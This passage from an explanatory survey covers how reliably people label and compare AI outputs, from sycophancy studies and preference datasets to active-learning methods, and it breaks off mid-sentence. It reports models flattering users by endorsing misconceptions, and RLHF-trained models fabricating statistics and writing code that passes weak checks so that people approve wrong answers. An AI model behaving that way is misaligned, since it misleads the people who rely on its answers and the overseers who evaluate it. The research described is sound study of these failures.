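Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing their mistakes. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions, including the belief that one should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. A language model wrote two paragraphs about each misconception, one correcting the user and one persuasively agreeing. The agreeing paragraph was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

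Five crowd workers compared each pair. They were asked only which answer was better and were told not to look anything up. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. An easy misconception was that sound can travel through a vacuum, and a hard one was that people share more genes with their siblings than with their parents. As with the syllogisms, people may find an argument more convincing when they already believe its conclusion.

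Mistakes in the intended labels may explain part of the drop on harder items. Sharma and colleagues measured each statement's difficulty by the probability that the AI model Claude 2 assigned to its being true, and they acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. True statements would tend to get higher probabilities and so be classed as harder, and a worker who correctly agreed with one would appear mistaken. One item, that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer, is false in the northern hemisphere but true in the southern.

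The crowd workers, however, were judging replies to someone else, which should make flattery easier to resist. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people who used sycophantic systems themselves rated the answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the systems again.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, the AI company Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' choices. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

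Agreement may have been the right response in many of these cases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. People chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

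The collections differed most when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often. The collections have different annotators, questions and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these explains the difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even appropriate choices can teach a model to associate agreement with reward. As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, we can tell whether a reward model has learned to reward accuracy or agreement only from cases where the two conflict because the user is wrong.

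### Answers trained to win approval

The misleading answers in these experiments were deliberate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers without anyone intending it. The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training, one at a time instead of in pairs.

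In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage. They could consult the passage, and they saw the model's choice and its argument for it. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

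| Task and source of the training reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, choices from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, yet people approved their answers more often. Judges put at least as much effort into checking the later answers. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

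The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and the reader cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the simple tests people tended to try. One such program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 27% of the full set.

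Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to imitate how people check programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

The reading task was hard from the start. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Readers had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much smaller than today's, so these error rates can't be applied to current systems. But rewarding a more capable model for passing weak checks would still favour answers that pass,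 whether or not they are right.

### What careful experts have that hurried raters lack

An LLMBar judge can check an answer against the instruction on the screen, while a crowd worker reading a paragraph about genetics can check it only against memory. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between the 94% agreement on LLMBar and the results for flawed or flattering answers. The studies also differ in how they selected pairs, what they told people to judge, how long people had and what people knew. Researchers have tested some of these explanations more than others.

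Wu and Aji tested the effect of instructions most directly. Asking their crowd workers about accuracy alone hardly helped them spot short answers with major errors. In AmbiBench, telling people which feature mattered did help, but they could see immediately whether a sentence mentioned an animal. Telling people to judge accuracy helps little if they can't tell, or don't check, whether a claim is true.

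None of the four experiments showed the same answers to similar people under different time limits. The closest evidence comes from Wen's reading task, where the correct answer to each question came from three to five people with no time limit, and readers with three minutes often answered incorrectly. But the readers with three minutes also saw a model's argument, so time may not be the only cause.

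The effect of knowledge is also hard to separate from the effect of time. Wu and Aji's experts had more education than the crowd workers and probably spent longer on each pair. Sharma's experiment comes closer to isolating knowledge, because similar workers did worse on harder misconceptions under the same conditions, but some of the intended labels were doubtful. Wen's programmers had relevant skills and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs written by the model after RLHF. Knowing a subject therefore only partly protects people from accepting wrong answers when a model has learned to pass the checks that knowledgeable people use.

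The effect of selecting clear pairs is uncertain because LLMBar and the earlier collections used different judges. As with the edited sentences, measuring this effect would require the same people to judge every pair, including those the researchers later rewrote or discarded.

### Raters of newer models

More recent studies suggest that people's choices are still unstable when the answers come from much better models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own questions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Only one answer in each pair used information about the person. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

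They preferred the same answer again in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The other 32% includes cases where they switched to "about the same", so fewer than 32% were complete reversals. These people were judging answers meant for themselves, so having to guess what somebody else wanted can't explain their inconsistency.

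Inconsistency may also distort the majority view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up a preference on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistencies tended to lean in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those reversals may be close votes that changed only because there were fewer voters.

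Even with reference material, people don't always prefer one answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of answers with the relevant background text in view and rated 39 of 96 pairs equally good. When they did choose, they agreed with an automated measure of correctness 72% of the time (confidence interval 59% to 82%). The automated measure may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

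Raters can do better with the right kind of help from AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They could search online and rated about 25 sentences an hour. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

However, on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. When people could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Since people's ratings were used for only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, this two-point gain implies that the human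 majority was now right on about 85% of those 280.

Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them trust it too much. Similarly, in Wen's reading task, a persuasive argument drew people towards wrong answers. Showing only evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, and some of the more leading kinds of help began to make them less accurate. Jain and colleagues studied single sentences, not pairs with conflicting styles, so we don't yet know whether evidence would protect people from a polished wrong answer.

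### When is a preference for style a mistake?

Style may be part of what people want from an answer, though the discussion so far has treated it as a distraction. An accurate answer is not much use if nobody can follow it. Wu and Aji give the example of a detailed, complicated explanation of black holes for an eight-year-old. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had polished, especially for clarity and excitement. Clarity is a merit in a scientific text, so preferring a text for its clarity is not an error of judgment.

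If two answers are equally correct and complete, it is reasonable to choose the better-written one. If people are asked to choose the more accurate answer and pick the less accurate one because it reads well, their label is wrong, just as it is wrong to label a whale a fish in a biology lesson. If they are asked only "Which is better?", it is harder to say whether a label is wrong, because they are free to decide how much accuracy matters.

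A fair test in that case is whether people would keep their choice after learning which statements are false. Almost anyone who had recommended waiting 24 hours to report the missing brother would withdraw that advice, so the original choice was a mistake by their own standards. But someone who prefers a lively history of Rome to a dull one might still prefer it after learning that one date is wrong. That preference is real, and a developer who wanted every date to be right should have asked about accuracy. The test resembles the one in VariErr NLI, where annotators could reject their own earlier reasons. The experiments on flawed and flattering answers did not include this step, so they can't show how many choices people would have taken back.

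A preference that is harmless in any single choice can still cause problems in training. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that, among answers of similar length, people are somewhat more likely to choose one containing the phrase "rather than". Such answers may have other merits, so choosing one isn't a mistake. But all four reward models in the study scored a sentence higher with a "rather than" clause than without it, so training could make the phrase much more common than readers would like.

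## Studies in which a learning system chooses what to ask people

In active learning, a system selects examples for people to label. It can, for instance, search for pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other more polished, to help show whether a reward model has learned to reward accuracy or polish. This approach works only if people can judge the examples the system selects. Many studies don't test that, because they take labels from an existing dataset instead of asking people.

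### Invented examples and real ones

In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that invented images and asked people to label them. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question showed a shapeless blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

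The threshold model helps to explain why. Suppose a learner blends a 5 gradually into a 7 and looks for the point where a person's answer switches, halving the remaining range with each question. Let the person's average criterion lie 40% of the way along, with noise whose standard deviation is 10% of the range. If each answer so far has been right, the next questions are these:

| Question | Position between 5 and 7 | Chance of a wrong answer |
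|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 16% |
| Second | 25% | 7% |
| Third | 37.5% | 40% |
| Fourth | 43.75% | 35% |

The chance of four right answers in a row is only 30%, and one wrong answer permanently confines the search to the wrong half. As the learner does better, its questions get closer to the criterion and the answers become less reliable.

Choosing from a pool of real examples avoids most of the blurred images, because whoever wrote each digit meant it to be a particular number. But the pool may not contain examples with the conflicting features that the learner needs, and as Tamkin and colleagues point out, a model can't request labels for examples that don't exist.

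ReQueST, a method that Reddy and colleagues published in 2019, trains a generative model on real recordings, then searches for synthetic scenes that would be informative but are still plausible according to that model. The generated digits in recent perception research are kept plausible in a similar way. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, but in 2022 Rahtz and colleagues used it with feedback from human contractors to train an agent that collected objects in a three-dimensional world. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors' feedback on synthetic scenes was therefore good enough to be useful, though the safety result doesn't measure how consistent it was.

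### Classifiers that fit the same data but disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *DIVERSIFY AND DISAMBIGUATE*, describe a method called DivDis that searches real data for conflicts. Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could sort them perfectly by animal or by background. A cow in a desert would show which is right, so the method also needs a second, unlabelled set that includes such pictures. It then works in four steps:

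1. Train a network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which has to label the original photographs correctly.
2. During the same training, penalise the heads if their answers on the unlabelled pictures are statistically related.
3. Rank the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' answers differ, and request labels for the top few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

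The training minimises a total of three penalties:

Σ *L*(label errors) + λ₁ Σ *L*(mutual information) + λ₂ Σ *L*(mix of answers)

The first term penalises mistakes on the original photographs. The second measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. The third discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

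Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information because rewarding disagreement alone could produce heads that use the same feature in opposite ways. In a set with equal numbers of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, a head that sorts by shape and one that sorts by colour have zero mutual information, because knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Two heads that both sort by shape have one bit of mutual information, even if they always give opposite answers, because both answers still depend entirely on shape.

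In one test, Lee and colleagues used images that each paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. During training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended label depended on the vehicle. A single label was enough to identify the head that did better on new combinations. They used 16 labels in most of their other experiments.

Lee and colleagues also made a version of Waterbirds whose training images contained no conflicts. The head that DivDis chose was 82% accurate on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When they instead trained two classifiers independently and used labels to choose between them, the chosen one was only 36% accurate on its worst combination. Independent classifiers tend to learn the same easy feature, in which case labels can't help because neither classifier has learned the right one.

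All these labels came from the datasets' answer keys, so the experiments show how few correct labels the method needs, but not how often people would supply them. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, choosing between two heads with a single label will fail 10% of the time, while using the majority of 15 labels will almost never fail. But if all the annotators use the wrong feature, the method will select the wrong head even with 15 labels.

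Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing a head without requesting new labels. Software can highlight the part of a picture that each head relies on, and a person can pick the head that uses the right part. In their example, two heads gave a training image the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle matters can choose the second head without labeling any images in which the digit and vehicle conflict.

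### Asking about whatever the model finds uncertain

A simpler approach is to train one classifier and ask people about the examples it is least sure of. If the classifier gives its top label a probability of 95% for one picture and 55% for another, the second picture is the better one to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues tested this rule by repeatedly labelling a batch of uncertain examples and retraining the classifier on the larger set.

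The results depended on whether the classifier was pretrained, meaning that it had already learned from a large general collection of images or text. With a pretrained classifier on Waterbirds, random selection needed five times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as asking about uncertain images. With the same number of labels, the classifier trained on uncertain images was 11 percentage points more accurate overall, and 25 points more accurate on birds against mismatched backgrounds. Random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels for photographs from wildlife cameras, 1.6 times as many for detecting people, and 1.3 times as many for product reviews. Without pretraining, asking about uncertain images was no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

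The pretrained classifiers disproportionately selected pictures in which bird and background conflicted, although nothing in the data identified these pictures as conflicting. A likely reason is that pretraining had already separated the two features. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could distinguish the four combinations of bird and background much better using a pretrained model's internal representation than using an untrained one's. The advantage over random selection grew as conflicting pictures became rarer, but it disappeared for tissue slides and satellite photographs, which look very different from the pretraining images.

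These labels, too, came from existing datasets. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs fairly accurate labels, which may require experts or well-trained annotators. Selecting pictures whose features conflict can raise the error rate. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of these pictures and 1% of the rest. If conflicting pictures make up 5% of the pool, a random batch will have about 1.5% wrong labels. If the system selects a batch with 40% conflicting pictures, 4.6% of the labels will be wrong, and most of the errors will be on the conflicting pictures, which matter most.

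A classifier can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the user's intention. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues studied systems that answer questions about pictures. Active learning kept selecting groups of questions that the models failed to learn, such as those that required outside knowledge or reading text in the picture. Removing these questions made active learning more efficient. The labels again came from existing datasets, and people can answer many of the questions that the models couldn't learn. But questions that a model can't learn from and questions that people can't answer both waste labels, and the model's uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish either kind from examples whose conflicting features make them useful to ask about.

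### Making the missing conflict

If no examples in the data have conflicting features, a system can create some by editing real examples. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) edit an image until a trained classifier's answer changes. A reviewer, whom they call the teacher, then decides whether the feature that should determine the label has changed too.

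In one of the datasets for recognising smiles, a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph tends to be more visible for one of the two labels. A classifier that relies on the tag may switch from "serious" to "smiling" when only the tag has changed. The teacher can see that the person is still serious, so the edited photograph goes into the training data labelled "serious". After retraining, the classifier should rely less on the tag.

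This method raised average accuracy across the four combinations of smile and tag from 51% to 80%. But the teacher in that experiment was a second classifier, trained on data without the misleading correlation. Bender and colleagues used a human teacher only for a much simpler task, judging the brightness of a square on a background whose brightness was also a shortcut. The human's feedback improved the classifier, but when a teacher accepted or rejected the edited images at random, the classifier did no better than guessing.

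People might find other edits much harder to judge. Bender and colleagues also classified follicles in rat ovaries as "primordial" or "growing". The correct label depends on layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger. In 272 of the 1,507 images, the follicle's size suggested the wrong label, so judging by size alone would be right 82% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 66% to 84%, again without a human teacher. To judge such an edit, a biologist would have to notice a change in a thin layer of cells, and in the experiments with builders and diggers, people often missed small but decisive changes to familiar items.

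### People who cannot answer yet

Annotators who can't decide may guess or say "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues compared wrong and missing answers mathematically. In their model, the learner can also propose a complete rule and receive a correct counterexample if the rule is wrong. They showed that any type of rule that can be learned efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned efficiently despite missing ones. They did not determine whether the reverse is true, but they found a case in which the learner needed vastly more questions when answers were wrong than when they were missing. Saying "I don't know" is therefore generally less damaging than guessing.

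The model assumes that people give the same answer whenever they see the same example, so repeating a question can't expose a mistake. The "unsure" experiments by Hampton and colleagues showed that people's doubts are less stable than that.

In one version of the model, Angluin and colleagues let the final rule classify the "I don't know" examples either way. That makes sense for a blur between a 5 and a 7, since nobody will mind which label it gets. It makes less sense for a blue square, where an annotator may say "I don't know" because nobody has explained whether shape or colour counts, and the user may care a great deal about the answer.

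People also resolve some doubts with experience. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, give the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. The person may be undecided about a page that sells basketball jerseys, then suddenly settle on a policy for all such pages after seeing several of them. The researchers call this an epiphany. The idea comes from the structured labelling experiments by Kulesza and colleagues.

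In the mathematical model, each new question about an undecided group has a probability β of producing an epiphany. The learner asks only about examples on which the remaining possible rules disagree, and ignores any "I don't know". With one undecided group and some perfectly accurate rule to find, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after no more than

*M* + *M*′ + (3/β) ln(4/δ)

questions. Here *M* is the standard limit for a person who always knows the answer, and *M*′ is a similar limit for the part of the task the person already understands. The last term allows for the wait. If β is 0.1, the epiphany takes ten questions on average, but a guarantee with δ = 0.05 has to allow for up to 131 extra questions. If the undecided group is small enough, the learner may reach the required accuracy without any epiphany.

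Huang and colleagues support this with proofs and simulations, not new human labels. They also assume that an epiphany is permanent and that the person's new policy is correct. The first assumption probably fails for some real decisions, since Kulesza's participants changed some of their labels within weeks. The second can fail because someone may settle firmly on a policy for jerseys that the asker doesn't want.

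### Comparisons that are too close to call

Many systems ask people to compare two examples instead of labelling one. In preference-based reinforcement learning, for instance, people watch two short clips of a robot and choose the better one, and a reward model learns from their choices. A system can find informative questions by training several reward models and selecting pairs of clips on which they disagree. But the models may disagree because the clips are nearly the same, in which case people will find it hard to choose.

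In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots turning a dial, hammering a nail or walking. People could skip a pair if neither clip was clearly better. The researchers varied the difference between the two clips' total scores under the task's own scoring rule. As the difference grew, people skipped fewer pairs and their choices matched the scoring rule more often.

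Mu and colleagues' method, CLARIFY, uses labellers' earlier answers and skipped questions to learn which pairs people can tell apart. It favours clear pairs, then selects those on which the reward models disagree most. The researchers compared it on the walking task with OPRL, which selects by disagreement alone. Labellers answered 100 questions in each of three runs per method.

| | OPRL | CLARIFY |
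|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could judge | 53% | 63% |
| Judgments that matched the scoring rule | 67% | 87% |
| Final score of the trained walker | 266 | 421 |

For every 100 questions, this is about 36 right and 18 wrong answers with OPRL, and 55 right and 8 wrong with CLARIFY. However, the researchers did the labelling themselves, and there were only three runs. Outside annotators who knew less about the tasks might have found even the clearer pairs difficult.

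Two clips can also have similar total scores when their features conflict. One clip might show a robot that walks upright but slowly, and another a robot that walks fast but stoops. Their totals could be equal even though the clips are easy to tell apart. Under the instructions for the walking task, labellers had to choose the steadier robot and consider speed only if the two were equally steady. The scoring rule instead combines posture and speed into a single number, so a fast robot can outscore a steadier one. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have come from labellers who followed their instructions.

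A good question has to be clear to people and still leave the system unsure of the answer, so pairs should not be chosen for clarity alone. When Mu and colleagues chose the clearest possible pairs, using a computer program in place of the labellers, robots succeeded at the dial task 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the full method. They suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another to teach the reward model much.

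### Errors that depend on the features

Methods for cleaning up labels often assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors depend on what the clips being labeled show. They used programs that had access to the right answers and flipped some of them, so no human judgments were involved.

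One kind of error affected only the pairs that the reward model rated closest to equal. With 30% of labels wrong, a simulated cheetah scored 182 when the errors fell on those pairs and 473 when they fell at random. A four-legged robot also did worse with errors on the near-equal pairs, but a two-legged walker did better, scoring 498 instead of 363. The scores varied a lot between runs.

Li and colleagues cleaned the labels with a method called RIME, which treats a label as suspect if it strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction. When the model has no clear prediction, a wrong label doesn't contradict it, so the error is hard to detect. This is a particular risk for active learning, which selects cases where the model has no clear prediction. In most of the conditions they tested, RIME was not the best method, even though the others had no explicit step for removing errors.

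Errors that depend on features can also be fairly harmless. Li and colleagues used an AI model to compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, yet the system that learned from it scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. But an annotator who sorts by colour instead of shape may make few mistakes and still make them on the examples that matter most.

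### Training people and rewording the question

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of adapting the system to their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using new human judgments about a simple delivery game. In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

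Suppose the destination is ten moves away. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves, picks up two coins and ends 11 moves from the destination. In another, it makes three moves straight towards the destination. The first vehicle has the better score so far, −1 against −3, but with perfect play from then on it will finish with 38 points and the second with 40. People who judge by immediate results should therefore choose the first clip, while those who judge the quality of the decisions should choose the second. Learning algorithms usually assume that people follow one of these rules, so they draw the wrong conclusion from anyone who follows the other.

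Showing people each clip's immediate score, or how far its decisions fell short of the best possible, moved their choices towards the rule based on that figure. Teaching people to calculate one of these figures also moved their choices towards its rule, in an experiment with ten people per group. In a different game, people trained to judge immediate results still did so more than an untrained group, but people trained in the harder calculation of how far decisions fell short did not apply it more than the untrained group, perhaps because they were tired.

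Rewording the question had smaller effects. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards the immediate score. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift. Each group had only nine people, and the tests compared individual answers, which may not be independent when they come from the same person. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards a different one, so the effect of a new wording needs testing before anyone relies on it.

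Labels that followed the intended rule more closely didn't always teach the system better. People trained to judge immediate results did so more consistently, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, because choices based on it may not be enough to identify the right reward function.

### Naming the uncertain feature

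A more direct approach is to tell people which feature the system needs to know about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns to carry a mug of coffee from a person's demonstrations. The person may reliably keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. In earlier work, Merker and others had the robot name the neglected feature and request more demonstrations. In the new method, the robot instead shows the person two movements that differ in that feature, explains that it is uncertain about the feature, and asks the person to focus on it when choosing.

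The method also changes what the robot assumes before it asks. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the laptop, discards what they seemed to reveal about distance from people, and treats objects such as an apple on the table as irrelevant. As a result, the most informative questions are about distance from people.

The probability that someone chooses movement *A* over movement *B* is

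*P*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ*w*ₗ(*A*ₗ − *B*ₗ)))

Here *w*ₗ is how much the person cares about feature *l*, *A*ₗ and *B*ₗ are the two movements' values for it, and βₗ is how much attention it receives. The method gives every feature the same attention in a bare comparison. When the question names a feature, the method sets attention to zero for all the others.

Considering only one feature can reverse a person's answer. In one example, a person gives distance from the laptop a weight of 2 and distance from people a weight of 1. Movement *A* stays one unit further from the laptop than movement *B*, and *B* stays one unit further from people than *A*. If attention is 1 for both features, the person will choose *B* 27% of the time. If they consider only distance from people, they will choose it 73% of the time. Neither answer is a mistake, but the robot will misinterpret an answer based on one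 feature if it assumes that the person weighed both.

The system will also misinterpret the answer if the person can't follow the instruction. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people who were told to judge by texture still often answered by shape. Someone comparing the two movements may likewise be unable to ignore a mug passing over a laptop. One precaution would be to show movements that differ only in the named feature, so that other features can't affect the comparison.

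In simulations, the revised starting assumptions improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated people followed every explanation perfectly, so Merker and colleagues also ran a user study. The revised assumptions and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two together worked better than either alone. Real people evidently followed the explanations well enough for the robot to learn more, at least for physical features they could see, such as the distance between a mug and a person.

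## What a contrastive label is worth, and how to collect usable ones

A system that can explain its questions well still has to choose which ones to put to people. The choice depends on how much the system would learn from a correct answer and how likely people are to give one.

Information theory combines the two in a single number. Suppose two readings of a task are equally likely, and one implies "yes" to a question while the other implies "no". An answer that is always right removes all the asker's doubt, which amounts to one bit of information. If people answer wrongly with probability *e*, an asker who hears "yes" can only be 1 − *e* sure of the first reading. The doubt that remains, in bits, is

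*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

and the label is worth 1 − *H*(*e*) bits. This is the most that a yes-or-no label with that error rate can be worth, because an asker who already favoured one reading would have less to learn.

| Error rate | Most that one label is worth | Fewest labels that could supply one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 3.6 |
| 45% | 0.007 bits | 138 |

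A label's value falls much faster than its accuracy. People mislabeled 45% of the misleading animals among the builders and diggers, and at that error rate a label is worth almost nothing.

The question on which models disagree most may therefore not be the best one to ask. Suppose ten models split five to five on a question that people get wrong 45% of the time, and nine to one on a question that people get wrong 5% of the time. If the asker treats each split as the odds on which answer is correct, a label on the first question provides 0.007 bits of information. On the second, the probability that a person gives the majority's answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86, so the label provides *H*(0.86) − *H*(0.05), or 0.30 bits, about 40 times as much.

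Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, apply the same subtraction to robots that learn from comparisons. They choose questions by taking the robot's uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty the person would have when answering. A robot that considers only its own uncertainty about how fast to move may ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. If the person values each extra metre per second at one point, then by the formula used for reward models they will choose the faster movement only 55% of the time, so the answer provides 0.007 bits of information. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that one popular rule for selecting questions gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

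In the user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 people answered questions about a real robot. Each person got 15 questions from each method in a random order. Participants found the questions chosen by the new method easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The method's model of human choice assumes that people rarely make mistakes when one option is much better. That suits a choice between two similar speeds, but it could fail when one option is a polished answer with a serious error, which people may choose confidently. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) instead assumes that people's error rate rises with the learning system's uncertainty. This assumption can also fail, because people gave nearly unanimous answers to about half of the digits designed to confuse classifiers. Trying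 a few questions on people first can give a better estimate of *e*.

### Noise that grows near the boundary

Over a long series of questions, does choosing them still beat picking examples at random? Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, answer this for a simple case. The examples lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the best label changes from "no" to "yes" at an unknown threshold θ. If η(*x*) is the probability that people say yes at point *x*, then near the threshold

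|η(*x*) − 1/2| is roughly proportional to |*x* − θ|^(κ − 1)

The number κ describes how blurred the boundary is. When κ is 1, people do better than chance by a fixed margin right up to the threshold. When κ is 2, that margin shrinks steadily as examples approach the threshold, where people do no better than chance. With a larger κ, their answers are close to chance over a wider range around the threshold.

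Castro and Nowak measure excess error, which is how much more often the learned rule is wrong than the best possible rule. In the worst case, after *n* labels, it shrinks like *n*^(−κ/(2κ − 2)) if the learner chooses its questions well and *n*^(−κ/(2κ − 1)) if it takes examples at random. For κ = 2, the rates are 1/*n* and 1/*n*^(2/3). The next table shows what these rates imply for cutting excess error to a tenth.

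| κ | Labels needed with chosen questions | Labels needed with random examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| Very large | Nearly 100 times as many | Nearly 100 times as many |

Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely value in practice, because small errors in measuring the features would turn a sharp jump into a slope. The S-shaped curve that Hampton fitted to category judgments also slopes through 50%, so κ = 2 applies there too. Choosing which questions to ask should therefore still help with ordinary borderline items, though much less than it would if people were reliable right up to the boundary.

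To get this benefit, the learner can assign a probability to every possible position of the threshold, then ask about the point that has half the probability on each side. If people are right 80% of the time, an answer gives one side 80% of the probability and leaves the other 20%, so later answers can correct a mistake. Halving the remaining range after each answer, as in the search between a 5 and a 7, doesn't allow such corrections. Castro and Nowak also ask only about points on a fixed grid, to limit how close the questions get to the threshold. Since a grid point might still lie almost on the threshold, they run the search on three slightly shifted grids and accept a result that two of them support.

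The advantage can vanish under a broader assumption about noise. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) allows for more than one best rule, as happens when both labels are equally likely throughout a region. Under this assumption, no method of choosing questions can guarantee faster learning than random sampling in commonly studied settings where examples are spread almost evenly. Conflicting features could produce such a region. If half of all annotators sort by colour and half by shape, the label on any blue square depends on who answers, however clearly blue and square it is.

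Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated a milder kind of noise on three standard datasets. With correct labels, asking about uncertain examples raised accuracy, averaged over the course of labelling, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. This average gain stayed positive on all three datasets even when 30% of the labels in the pool were wrong. On only one dataset, errors concentrated on hard examples reduced the gain more than random errors did. Uy found no evidence that errors on hard examples did extra damage when comparing runs with about the same number of wrong labels.

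This is good evidence that asking about uncertain cases can still be useful when labels are moderately noisy. But each simulated learner started with 20 correct labels, and no label had more than a 45% chance of being wrong. Uy's simulations therefore don't cover examples that most people get wrong.

### What a vote can correct

If five people answer independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

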